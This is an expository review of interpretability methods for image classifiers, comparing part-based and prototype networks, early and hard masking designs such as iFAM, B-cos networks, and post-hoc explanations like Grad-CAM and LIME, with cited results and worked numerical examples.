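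Results on flowers show why accuracy is a poor test of the parts a classifier finds. A transformer trained with PDiscoNet's losses and four parts classified 95.5% of flower pictures correctly, but the regions it treated as foreground had an overlap score of only 2% with the flower (the area they shared divided by the total area they covered together). With PDiscoFormer's losses, accuracy was 99.5% and the overlap score was 73%. The first network was probably accurate because information about the flower had already spread to the locations it selected, though the flower's surroundings may also have helped.

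Accuracy also depends on *K*, the number of parts. With a convolutional network, PDiscoNet's accuracy on birds rose from 86.2% with 4 parts to 87.5% with 16. On PartImageNet, a more varied set of animals and vehicles, it fell from 89.0% with 25 parts to 86.1% with 50. With a transformer, PDiscoNet's accuracy on birds fell from 88.6% to 84.0% as *K* rose from 4 to 16, while PDiscoFormer's stayed near 89%. In every comparison, the larger *K* gave parts that agreed better with human annotations, even when accuracy fell.

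A large *K* can also lead the model to use the background again. The presence loss requires every part to appear somewhere, and dropping parts at random encourages each one to help predict the label. If the object has too few useful parts, the model's surplus parts will probably cover other predictive regions, such as water. Aniraj and colleagues describe this problem in their later work on iFAM, a model that builds on PDiscoFormer and lets a user drop a part that captures a spurious cue.

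### Whether the displayed patch is the one that counted

ProtoPNet's boxes rest on the same assumption as class activation maps, that each location describes the pixels underneath it. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related model that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. They blackened the pixels that the display ranked highest, up to 2% of the picture, and measured how much of the similarity remained. If the display is right, the similarity should fall sharply. For comparison, they also blackened random pixels and pixels chosen by PRP, a post-hoc method that traces a similarity score back through the layers to the picture.

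| Remaining similarity (1 = no effect) | Enlarged map | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, prototypes | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| ProtoPNet, patches of test pictures | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoTree, prototypes | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| ProtoTree, patches of test pictures | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

These figures are for ResNet-50 on bird pictures. ProtoTree's display was barely better than choosing pixels at random. ProtoPNet's was much better, probably in part because its pictures were cropped to the bird, which makes the bird harder to miss.

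The errors made ProtoTree look more biased than it was. With the enlarged map, 35.4% of its prototypes seemed to show background, meaning that less than 5% of the displayed patch lay on the bird. With PRP, the figure was 0.5%. In one example, the display suggested that the model was comparing tree branches, when the bird had also contributed to the match. The 0.5% is not exact, because removing the pixels that PRP chose left most of ProtoTree's similarity intact. But the comparison shows that users cannot assume that the boxes show what the model compared. It also complicates the case for prototypes, which Chen and colleagues offered as an alternative to post-hoc explanation, because a post-hoc method was needed here to locate them properly.

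Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, left the displayed box unchanged and searched for changes to the rest of the picture that would most reduce the similarity to the best-matching prototype. These changes would have no effect if the match depended only on the box. For ProtoPNet, the similarity fell by 23.7% on average, and 13.5 more prototypes from other species overtook the original one. Accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%.

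The search looks for the most damaging changes, so the result shows that pixels outside the box can matter, but doesn't measure how much they matter in an ordinary photograph. A small drop would not prove that these pixels can't matter, since a stronger search might find a more damaging change.

As a remedy, Sacha and colleagues pass each training picture through the network a second time with everything outside the displayed region removed, and penalize any difference between the two similarity maps. They combine this with a simpler technique that covers random rectangles of the training pictures with gray or noise. The table compares each model's usual training with the best variant they found.

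| Model | Similarity lost, usual training | Similarity lost, best variant | Accuracy on altered pictures, usual training | Accuracy on altered pictures, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 68.2% | 74.0% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 76.0% | 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 70.4% | 78.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 75.8% | 81.5% |

Random rectangles alone produced much of the improvement, cutting ProtoPNet's loss of similarity to 5.0% and raising its accuracy on unaltered pictures to 78.6%. They were also the best variant for TesNet. The extra pass adds about 40% to training time.

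Such training reduces outside influence but cannot rule it out. Other methods restrict the input that can reach a prototype. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) calculates exactly which pixels can reach each location, displays those pixels, and limits the receptive field to about the size of an object part. This limit is a compromise, because too small a field may reduce accuracy and too large a field no longer isolates a part. *ProtoMask* (2025) first cuts the picture into segments, then passes them through the network as separate views.

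### Whether the network and people see the same resemblance

A correctly placed box doesn't establish that "this looks like that". ProtoPNet measures similarity as a distance between vectors, and the formula doesn't ensure that this distance matches human judgment. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that the explanation only makes sense if ProtoPNet scores patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested both directions of this condition.

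In the first experiment, they added noise to correctly classified pictures. The noise was too faint for people to see, changing each color value by at most about 3% of its range. They chose it to move a prototype's best match somewhere absurd. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach better than its head. They counted an attack as a success if it moved the best match of any of the five best-matching prototypes to an arbitrary location. The attacks succeeded on 99.5% of 200 pictures with ResNet-18 and on 93.0% with ResNet-34.

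This result is not very surprising, since deliberate noise can fool most neural networks, and most users will never come across such a picture. The second experiment is closer to ordinary use. The researchers applied heavy JPEG compression to the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. The compression is hard to see, but it is a spurious cue to the species. ProtoPNet with ResNet-18 scored 80.2% when the test pictures had the same pattern of compression and only 44.8% when none were compressed.

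An explanation from this network might show two similar wings side by side, and a user would conclude that the wing decided the answer, when in fact the match depended heavily on compression artefacts that the user could not see. Such an explanation is plausible but not faithful, even if both boxes are in the right place. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They worry most about medical images, where people are less likely to notice an absurd match than with birds.

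Both problems have partial remedies. Training on pictures with deliberately harmful noise cut the success rate of the first attack to 34.0% for ResNet-18, but accuracy on normal pictures fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing half of the training pictures at random, regardless of species, did much less harm to accuracy, which was 76.3% on uncompressed pictures, though the similarities still changed somewhat with compression. This second remedy works only if someone has already thought of compression as a possible cue.

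Users may also benefit from knowing which property of a patch caused the match. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds this explanation to ProtoPNet by altering properties such as color or shape and measuring how much the similarity changes. A later model, LucidPPN, separates color and shape within the classifier itself. It relies on PDiscoNet to find the parts, so any mistakes in part discovery carry over to the classifier.

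### Part-based classifiers since 2025

ProtoPNet's basic scheme is still in use. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) describes a general prototype network in almost the same terms, with a maximum similarity for each prototype followed by a linear layer, but leaves the similarity measure open. The choice of measure may affect robustness as well as accuracy. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet was so robust to their changes because it projects each location onto the prototype instead of measuring a distance. TesNet remained about as robust when they removed its special loss terms, which supports their explanation.

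Much recent work tries to make these models easier to train or more widely useful. *OPAL* (2026) replaces ProtoPNet's several training stages with one, and *ProtoQuant* (2026) extends prototypes from telling similar species apart to general image classification. The many variants are difficult to compare, and *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the lack of standardized evaluation as an open problem, along with the number and quality of prototypes and obstacles to practical use.

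*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) responds most directly to the criticism about location. It describes each part using only that part's own patches, and does the same for pairs of parts. A part *k* adds the following term to the score of class *c*:

$$z_c^{(k)} = s\,w_k\,\big(\cos(\bar f_k, P_{ck}) - 1\big)$$

Here $\bar f_k$ is the vector that describes the part, $P_{ck}$ is the class's prototype for it, $w_k$ is the share of the object that the part covers, and *s* is a learned scale. The cosine is 1 for a perfect match and lower otherwise, so if *s* is positive a part can only lower a class's score, and the classifier picks the class whose score is lowered least. If *s* is 20, a head that covers 20% of the bird and has a cosine of 0.9 lowers the score by 0.4 points, while a wing that covers 50% and has a cosine of 0.7 lowers it by 3. The class score is exactly the sum of these terms and the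 similar terms for pairs, so the user can see how much each part and pair lowered it.

The paper concludes that each term depends only on the patches it is credited to. This is slightly too strong, because $w_k$ also depends on the size of the whole object, so a larger tail makes the head count for less. The weighting also gives small parts little influence, even if the bill is what distinguishes two species. But the content of the background cannot affect a part's description, which neither ProtoPNet nor PDiscoFormer can guarantee. The design still compares learned vectors, so people may not see the same resemblance.

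## The view that a classifier must be prevented from seeing the rest

In most of the designs above, the lake can affect the answer even when the map highlights only the bird, either because the classifier receives a weakened signal from the lake or because information about the lake has already spread to the bird's location. A user who sees that map will probably conclude that the lake played no part. Training may make a network rely on the lake less, but it can't guarantee this for the next picture, so some researchers want the architecture to provide the guarantee. It can do this by removing the unattended regions before the classifier receives them, or by letting every region through and accounting exactly for what each one contributed to the score.

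### Late and early masking

Aniraj and colleagues write the usual attention design as

$$y = g\big(h_p(x)\odot h_s(x)\big)$$

The feature extractor $h_p$ turns the picture *x* into a deep feature map, the selector $h_s$ produces a mask, and ⊙ multiplies the two location by location. The last layers, *g*, turn the result into class scores *y*. This is late masking, because $h_p$ has processed the whole picture by the time the mask acts. In early masking the selector runs first and produces a binary mask *s*, and the predictor computes its features from the selected regions only:

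$$y = g\big(h_p(x, s)\big), \qquad s = h_s(x)$$

An invented example shows how the mask's timing and hardness combine. Suppose a channel that responds to water has the value 0 at the bird and 6 at the lake. One layer then mixes the two locations, giving each 70% of its own value plus 30% of the other's. The soft mask gives the bird a weight of 0.9 and the lake 0.1, and the hard mask gives them 1 and 0.

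| Mask | Water signal at the bird | Water signal at the lake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 4.20 | 6.00 |
| Soft, late | 1.62 | 0.42 | 2.04 |
| Hard, late | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Soft, early | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Hard, early | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The late hard mask still passes 30% of the water signal, all of it from the bird's location. The early soft mask passes only 10%, but later layers can amplify it again, so only the early hard mask avoids both problems.

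When the mask is applied makes a large difference in real networks too. Aniraj and colleagues compare two classifiers that both used masks from a segmentation network trained with supervision to outline objects. On ordinary CUB pictures, the classifier scored 91.4% with the early mask and 90.7% with the late one. On Waterbird200, which puts the same birds on misleading backgrounds, it scored 88.8% with the early mask and 74.8% with the late one. Both classifiers had good outlines of the bird, so most of the gap probably comes from background information that was already in the deep features.

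Replacing iFAM's hard masks with soft ones mattered much less in their tests, lowering accuracy on Waterbird200 only from 86.1% to 85.7%. But training had already pushed the soft masks' weights close to 0 or 1, and a mask with more intermediate values might leak more information from the rest of the image.

Training the classifier without the background from the start also helps. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, trained a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-S, on CUB and tested it on birds with changed backgrounds. Accuracy was 55.8% with the backgrounds in place, 67.1% when the researchers masked them in the test pictures, and 77.3% when they masked the training pictures as well. This lowered accuracy by about two points on CUB's own pictures, where the background agrees with the training data and can help.

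### How iFAM blocks the background

iFAM consists of two vision transformers in sequence. The first is the selector. It uses PDiscoFormer to divide the patches of the picture among *K* parts and the background. PDiscoFormer's weights are soft, so iFAM converts them into a hard assignment of each patch to one part or to the background. It then merges all the parts into a single mask, with $s_i = 1$ if patch *i* belongs to any part and $s_i = 0$ if it belongs to the background.

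The second transformer, the predictor, classifies the picture from the patches with $s_i = 1$. It enforces the mask inside self-attention by adding a matrix *M* to the comparison scores before the softmax:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D}} + M\right)V$$

The entry of *M* for a pair of patches is 0 if the mask keeps both and −∞ if it removes either. Because $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, softmax gives a removed patch a weight of exactly zero. Suppose the head patch's query has scores of 2 with itself, 1 with the wing and 3 with the lake. Ordinary softmax gives the lake 67% of the head patch's attention. With the mask, the head patch gets 73%, the wing 27% and the lake 0%.

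The predictor applies *M* in every layer, which also blocks indirect routes. If it applied the mask only in the last layer, the head could pick up information about the lake in the first layer and pass it on. The predictor's few register tokens, which are extra vectors that belong to no patch, may attend only to the foreground.

A hard mask makes the selector difficult to train. Networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a number changed slightly. Raising a patch's foreground weight from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change a binary mask, so the gradient is zero and the selector can't learn from the predictor's mistakes. iFAM avoids this problem with the straight-through gradient. It uses the hard mask to compute the answer, but the gradient of the soft weights to update the selector.

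Suppose there is only one part, and the selector gives the patch with the bill a weight of 0.4 for that part and 0.6 for the background. The predictor then doesn't receive the bill. If the gradient indicates that including the patch would lower the loss, training raises the patch's weight for the part, and once that weight passes 0.5, the bill enters the mask. This approximation treats a sudden jump as a gradual slope, but it lets the predictor influence which regions the selector chooses.

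*Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) gives a further reason to close the leaks. It compares one-stage and two-stage models that predict attributes of an object's parts. The one-stage models and those with soft masks often produced masks that covered only some of the relevant part, apparently because they could get the missing information through the leaks. A predictor that comes after an early hard mask can't get that information elsewhere, so the mask has to grow until it covers the part.

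The straight-through version produced the most complete masks. On birds, its parts scored 73.9 on the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement with human part labels; random grouping scores about 0 and perfect agreement scores 100. PDiscoFormer scored 47.8. The paper warns that the two models were trained differently. But if the paper's explanation is right, a leak lets hidden information through and also removes the pressure on the map to be complete.

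iFAM needs two passes through a transformer, but the second can skip the removed patches once training is over. Aniraj and colleagues estimate that for a picture of 196 patches, of which the selector keeps 30%, the total cost is about 30% higher than for a single standard transformer. Training offers no such saving, because the straight-through gradient needs the whole picture in both stages.

### What the guarantee leaves open

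According to Aniraj and colleagues, their masks ensure that only attended regions influence the prediction. This is true of the predictor once the mask is fixed, but the selector computes the mask from the whole image, so a change to the background can change the mask and therefore the answer. For example, a selector might keep a bird's feet when the image contains water and its head when it doesn't. The predictor would receive no water pixels, but its answer could still depend on the water. In the extreme case, called label encoding, the choice of patches reveals the label regardless of what the patches contain.

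Aniraj and colleagues deliberately give the selector the whole image. They argue that a network often needs an object's surroundings to find it, even if they interfere with naming it. Restricting the selector's view would give a stronger guarantee but might make it miss the bird.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the mask excludes the background. With eight parts, iFAM's foreground on Waterbird200 had an overlap score of 68.6% with the bird, and the selector often assigned background objects to bird parts. In a cat and dog task where most training pictures of cats were taken indoors, one of the eight parts consistently covered indoor objects.

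Because the parts are explicit, users can correct some of these mistakes without retraining the model. One method removes a patch if it lies farther from its part's prototype than 99% of the patches assigned to that part in training. This raised the overlap with the bird to 72.4%. Another method drops each part in turn on a validation set and permanently removes any part whose absence helps. Dropping the indoor part raised iFAM's accuracy on the worst group of cats and dogs by 2.9 percentage points, while the same procedure gained only 1.3 points in PDiscoFormer. Late masking may explain the smaller gain, since information about a dropped part can remain in the features of the other parts.

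### Which designs restrict the input

Many classifiers select regions with a hard mask, but only some keep the other regions from entering the network. This approach is older than transformers. *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014) describes a network that never receives the full image. At each step it takes a glimpse, a set of patches at several resolutions centred on one location. It combines the glimpse's content with its location, updates an internal state and chooses the next location.

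This restriction is stricter than iFAM's in one respect, because parts of the image that the network has not yet glimpsed also cannot influence where it looks next. The coarser patches may still include some of the surroundings. Choosing a location is also a discrete step without a useful gradient, and Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* that such models at first struggled with natural photographs.

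A later method, learning to explain (L2X), has one network choose a fixed number of patches and a second network classify the masked picture. *Bounded logit attention* (Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer, 2021) adapted L2X to photographs of cats and dogs, selecting 8 of 49 patches. The classifier scored 96% with the soft masks used in training but 50%, no better than guessing, with the hard masks meant for use afterwards. The selected patches also showed nothing meaningful. The classifier had evidently learned to rely on the mixture that the soft masks let through.

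Baumhauer and colleagues designed bounded logit attention to make the soft and hard versions agree. A small module computes a score for each location of the feature map and replaces every positive score with 0. During training, softmax turns these bounded scores into weights for averaging the feature vectors. After training, the model keeps only the locations with a bounded score of 0 and averages their feature vectors with equal weight.

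| Location | Score | Bounded score | Ordinary softmax | Weight in training | Weight after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3.0 | 0 | 92% | 47% | 50% |
| Wing | 0.5 | 0 | 8% | 47% | 50% |
| Lake | −2.0 | −2.0 | 1% | 6% | 0% |

The bound makes all the top locations equal in training, so removing the others changes little. The number of selected locations can also vary from picture to picture, which L2X doesn't allow. But the bound can fail. When Baumhauer and colleagues gave the module a summary of the whole picture, it learned scores of around −1,000, far below the bound, and then selected a single location.

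Baumhauer and colleagues describe the explanations as faithful by construction. This is correct for the feature map, since the unselected vectors do not enter the average. But the mask acts after the convolutional layers have combined information from different parts of the picture, so it restricts only the features. The paper displays each selected location as the square of the picture beneath it, and mentions that the location could instead be spread over its receptive field. With a large receptive field, that would highlight much of the picture and give the user little information, but it would be closer to what the guarantee covers.

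*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) also masks features, at several depths. A convolutional network first processes the whole picture in stages with ever coarser grids, for example 14 by 14 and then 7 by 7. At each stage, a small network scores every location and converts each score into a 0 or a 1 with the Gumbel-softmax trick. This trick adds random noise to the scores and uses a smooth approximation for the gradient. AIM multiplies the features by the resulting binary mask. Starting from the coarsest grid, it enlarges each masked map, adds it to the next finer one, and classifies the picture from the sum.

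AIM needs no annotations beyond the image labels, because each stage has its own classification loss, which trains the mask to keep useful locations. For datasets with misleading backgrounds, Alshami and colleagues add a penalty that depends on the share *r* of locations a mask keeps:

$$L_{mask} = (r - \tau)^2$$

The target τ starts at 1 and falls to 0.35 or 0.25 during training. The penalty also applies if the mask keeps too little, so the size of the displayed region depends partly on the designer's choice of τ, much as it depends on λ in SCOUTER.

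Alshami and colleagues describe the relationship between masks and predictions as "what you see causes what you get". The masks determine which feature vectors reach the final classifier, but those vectors can contain background information from earlier layers. The researchers also tried masking features between stages, so that each stage received only what the previous mask had kept. This would have blocked the background sooner, but the masks tended to keep everything. Accuracy on birds was 84.0% at best, compared with almost 89% for the usual design.

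Dallain and colleagues restrict the input without training anything new. They pass the whole image through DINO, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, and use its class token's attention as a map. They then reveal a square of 3 by 3 patches around the highest value, suppress that area of the map and repeat, up to ten times. After each step, DINO and an existing linear classifier process only the revealed patches. The method is named after saccades, the quick eye movements people use to scan a scene.

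The model recovered most of its original accuracy with less than half of the pixels, but needed nearly all of them to recover the rest. Cropping may have caused some of the shortfall, since the classifier had been trained on complete images. The result therefore cannot show how much accuracy a network would lose if it had learned to classify from a few regions, as iFAM does.

Two recent designs only partly restrict the input. In *LookThere! Sparse Vision by Reinforced Selection* (2026), the selector receives a low-resolution copy of the picture, and the main network receives only the chosen patches at high resolution. The model then adds the selector's low-resolution features to restore context, which can reintroduce information about the background. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) masks the picture itself, but trains the same classifier on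 the masked and unmasked versions and rewards it for representing both alike. If the classifier uses the lake in the unmasked picture, this reward may lead the mask to include the lake.

| Design | What the mask restricts | What the selector sees |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent attention (2014) | Input | Earlier glimpses only |
| L2X | Input, with soft masks in training | Whole picture |
| iFAM | Input | Whole picture |
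| Saccade-inspired classifier | Input | Whole picture |
| LookThere | High-resolution input only | Low-resolution copy of the picture |
| Bounded logit attention | Final feature map | Features of the whole picture |
| AIM | Feature maps at several depths | Features of the whole picture |

### Adding up local evidence

A classifier that processes the whole image can still show what it used if its score is an exact sum of contributions from different locations. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens, 2025) describes such a model, built to grade eye diseases from photographs of the retina. The model's last layer computes an evidence map $A_c$ for each class *c*, and the class score is the average of that map over all locations.

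The arithmetic is that of class activation mapping, but here the map is a step inside the network, so training can act on it. Djoumessi and colleagues add a penalty on the total size of the evidence:

$$L = L_{class} + \lambda \sum_{i,j,c} |A_c^{ij}|$$

The penalty pushes the evidence toward zero wherever it doesn't help, so the classifier has to rest its answer on fewer places.

How to interpret such a map depends on how much of the picture can affect each location. The researchers tried two networks as the first part of their model, on pictures 512 pixels wide. Their version of ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 427 pixels, so one location can cover most of the retina. BagNet-33 has a receptive field of only 33 pixels, so each location covers just a small patch. With BagNet alone, a bright spot on the evidence map would correspond to evidence in that patch.

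A field of 33 pixels is too small for some lesions, so the hybrid model adds self-attention between the network and the evidence map. Locations within the same window can then exchange information, which gives the model more context but means that the evidence at one location may come from another. For macular degeneration, accuracy was 74.5% with BagNet alone, 76.8% with self-attention, and 77.3% with both self-attention and the penalty. For diabetic eye disease, self-attention made almost no difference, and the penalty lowered accuracy slightly. A strong penalty often led the model to miss late stages of disease, which were rare in the training data.

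### One linear map for the whole network

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, in *B-cos Networks*, trace the score all the way back to the pixels. An ordinary unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs *x* by weights *w* and adds up the results. The sum depends on the length of both vectors and on the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit scales the weights to length 1, written $\hat w$, and reduces the output when inputs and weights point in different directions:

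$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = |\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w^\top x$$

With *B* = 1 this is a linear unit. If *B* = 2 and the input is (3, 4), weights of (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6 with the input, so the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 instead of the linear unit's 3. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input and give the maximum output of 5. Training the network to score the correct class highly therefore pushes its weights to resemble patterns in pictures of that class.

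For a given picture, the cosine factor is just a number, and each layer amounts to multiplication by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix *W(x)*, and the scores are

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x$$

The score of a class is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's values times the weights in that class's row of *W(x)*. The sum runs over the pixels themselves, so the receptive field is not an obstacle. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that common networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, also reduce to a linear map for each picture. The weights in those maps usually look like noise to people, whereas the weights from B-cos units look like the object, so a picture of them can serve as the explanation.

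The exact sum is easy to misread because *W(x)* changes with the picture. In the example with *B* = 2, suppose the 3 comes from the bird, the 4 from the lake, and the weights are (1, 0). The bird contributes 1.8 and the lake contributes 0. If the lake's value drops to 0, the input and the weights point in the same direction, and the output rises to 3. The lake had therefore lowered the score by 1.2 points, even though its listed contribution was zero. The sum shows how the network composed this score, but not what the score would be without the lake. If a hard early mask hides the lake, removing the lake cannot change the score as long as the mask stays the same.

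Böhle and colleagues removed the standard components ReLU, max pooling and batch normalization so that the whole network could still be reduced to one matrix. They replaced each unit with two B-cos units and passed on the larger output. On ImageNet, the resulting networks ranged from 1.9 percentage points below their ordinary versions to 0.6 above, and longer training closed the gap for one of them. Training and prediction took up to 60% longer. A higher *B* makes the explanations clearer but lowers accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.8% at *B* = 1.25 to 92.6% at *B* = 2.25. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to transformers and restored normalization.

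Nothing in a B-cos network prevents it from using a spurious cue. Böhle and colleagues found units that responded mainly to watermarks, which can help a network classify images if only some classes have them. The network's explanations showed the researchers what these units were detecting, but did not stop the network from using the watermarks.

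## The view that explanations are better computed after training

Each of the designs above requires planning for the explanation before training, for example by adding a branch, learning prototypes or masking the picture. Supporters of post-hoc explanation prefer to train whichever network classifies best and work out afterwards which parts of the picture it relied on.

Computing explanations after training has the advantage of working with almost any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue that an explanation method should treat the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so that it also works on future classifiers and lets people compare very different models. Madsen and colleagues observe that companies usually lack the expertise to build their own interpretable networks, so they start with an off-the-shelf model and think about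 explanations later.

Post-hoc methods also leave accuracy unchanged. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compared two versions of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on ImageNet. Class activation mapping requires different final layers, which raised the classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM works on the original network, so the error stayed at 30.4%, and its maps located objects about as well as those from class activation mapping. This argument is weaker against B-cos networks, some of which were at least as accurate as their ordinary versions.

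The argument most relevant to attention is that an attention weight describes one intermediate step, and later layers may ignore what it selected. Post-hoc methods try to measure how parts of the image affect the class score.

### Grad-CAM and gradient times input

Grad-CAM starts from the feature map of the last convolutional layer. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel *k* at location $(i,j)$, $y^c$ for the score of class *c* before the softmax, and *Z* for the number of locations. The method computes how much the score would change if each value changed slightly, and averages these gradients over all locations to get one weight per channel. It then adds up the weighted channels and replaces negative results with zero:

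$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In a network that ends in averaging and one linear layer, these weights equal those of class activation mapping up to a constant factor. In other networks, averaging the gradients can produce a misleading map. Suppose a channel has the value 3 at a bird's head and 6 at the lake, and the later layers multiply it by 4 at the head and by 0 at the lake. This can happen in VGG-16 because its final layers have separate weights for each location.

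| | Head | Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Feature value | 3 | 6 |
| Gradient of the score | 4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (average gradient of 2, times value) | 6 | 12 |
| Each location's own gradient, times value | 12 | 0 |

The lake has no effect on the score, yet it is the brightest spot on the Grad-CAM map.

The last row of the table uses gradient times input, which keeps each location's own gradient. For a region or word *t* that the model represents by a vector $e_t$, the method multiplies the vector by the gradient of the score *f* entry by entry and adds up the results:

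$$G_t = e_t^\top\, \nabla_{e_t} f(x)$$

If the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, $G_t$ is exactly what *t* contributes. But neural networks are not linear, and a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. If a network's score rises with the amount of water in the picture but levels off at 1, the gradient is zero for a picture with plenty of water. Gradient times input then assigns the water a contribution of zero, although removing all of it would lower the score by 1.

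Grad-CAM's maps are coarse (14 by 14 for VGG-16), so Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply them by the output of guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method that picks out fine detail. The combined image shows a tiger cat's stripes and pointed ears. This detail could come from the outlines in the photograph, even though it looks convincing.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018), one of several critiques that Madsen and colleagues cite, introduced a test for this problem. The researcher replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and computes the map again. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal, because randomizing the weights erases what it learned. Some maps barely change, so they cannot faithfully explain the trained network. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the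 weights and still highlight the wrong region.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, doesn't need gradients. It divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, called super-pixels, and makes many copies in which a random selection of patches is gray. It records the classifier's probability for each copy and fits a simple linear model that predicts this probability from the patches still visible. The weights *w* of the linear model are the explanation. LIME chooses them to minimize

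$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2$$

Here *z* is an altered copy of the picture *x*, *f(z)* is the classifier's probability for it, and *z′* is a list of ones and zeros showing which patches are visible. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that are close to the original. LIME also limits the number of patches with nonzero weights so that a person can understand the result.

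Suppose a classifier gives a picture a 90% probability of showing a waterbird. The probability is 40% with the lake grayed out, 80% with the head grayed out and 30% with both grayed out. A linear model with an intercept fits these four numbers exactly, with a weight of 0.5 for the lake and 0.1 for the head, so the classifier relied mostly on the lake.

The weights are harder to interpret when regions can substitute for each other. If the probability is 90% with either region visible and 10% with neither, and all four copies count equally, LIME gives each region a weight of 0.4. But graying out only one region leaves the probability at 90%. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when the model is highly nonlinear even near the picture. They also note that patches can't explain every decision. For example, a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures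 "retro" relies on the color of the whole picture.

The method can still reveal a serious problem that a classifier's accuracy does not. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a text classifier that told messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

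LIME's explanation also depends on which copies it happens to draw. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this because copies very different from the original get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

A deeper problem is that a photograph with gray patches looks unlike anything in the training data. If the probability drops when LIME covers the bird's head, the classifier may have relied on the head, or it may have reacted to the strange gray shape. Any other method of erasing pixels has the same problem. As a remedy, Madsen and colleagues describe including partly erased examples in training so that the model learns to handle them. This works without a special architecture, but it gives up on explaining an existing network without changing it.

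### A high weight can contribute nothing

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, make the mathematical case against reading attention weights as explanations. They study a text classifier small enough to analyze exactly. It has a single layer of attention and decides whether a film review is positive. As in a transformer, each word *t* has a vector $e_t$ that gives it a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the class token's query *q* determines the attention weights $\alpha_t$. A final linear layer $W_\ell$ converts the weighted average of the values into a score, and a positive score means a positive review. For a single head, this gives

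$$f(x) = W_\ell \sum_t \alpha_t v_t = \sum_t \alpha_t r_t, \qquad r_t = W_\ell v_t$$

The number $r_t$ is the value that the final layer computes for word *t*. Each word contributes its attention weight times $r_t$, so the weight alone doesn't determine the contribution. The same is true of image regions in a classifier of this form. In the following invented example, a positive score means "waterbird".

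| Region | Attention weight | Reading | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bill | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Grass | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Score | | | 0.5 |

The sky gets most of the attention but contributes nothing to the "waterbird" score. The grass lowers that score, which a user can't see from the attention map because attention weights are never negative.

Lopardo and colleagues then prove what the post-hoc methods compute for this model. For one head, with *d* the length of the key vectors and $W_v$ and $W_k$ the matrices that produce values and keys, the gradient is

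$$\nabla_{e_t} f(x) = \alpha_t W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt d}\,\big(r_t - f(x)\big)\,W_k^\top q$$

The first term is the effect on the score of a small change in the word through its value, and the second is the effect through how much attention the word receives. Extra attention raises the score only if the word's reading is higher than the current score, because softmax takes that attention away from other words. Both terms include the final layer, which attention weights leave out.

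The attention term also means that a region with zero contribution can still affect the score. In the example, the sky lowers the score by drawing attention away from the bill. If the sky were removed and softmax redistributed its weight in proportion, the bill would get 0.75 and the grass 0.25, and the score would rise from 0.5 to 1.25.

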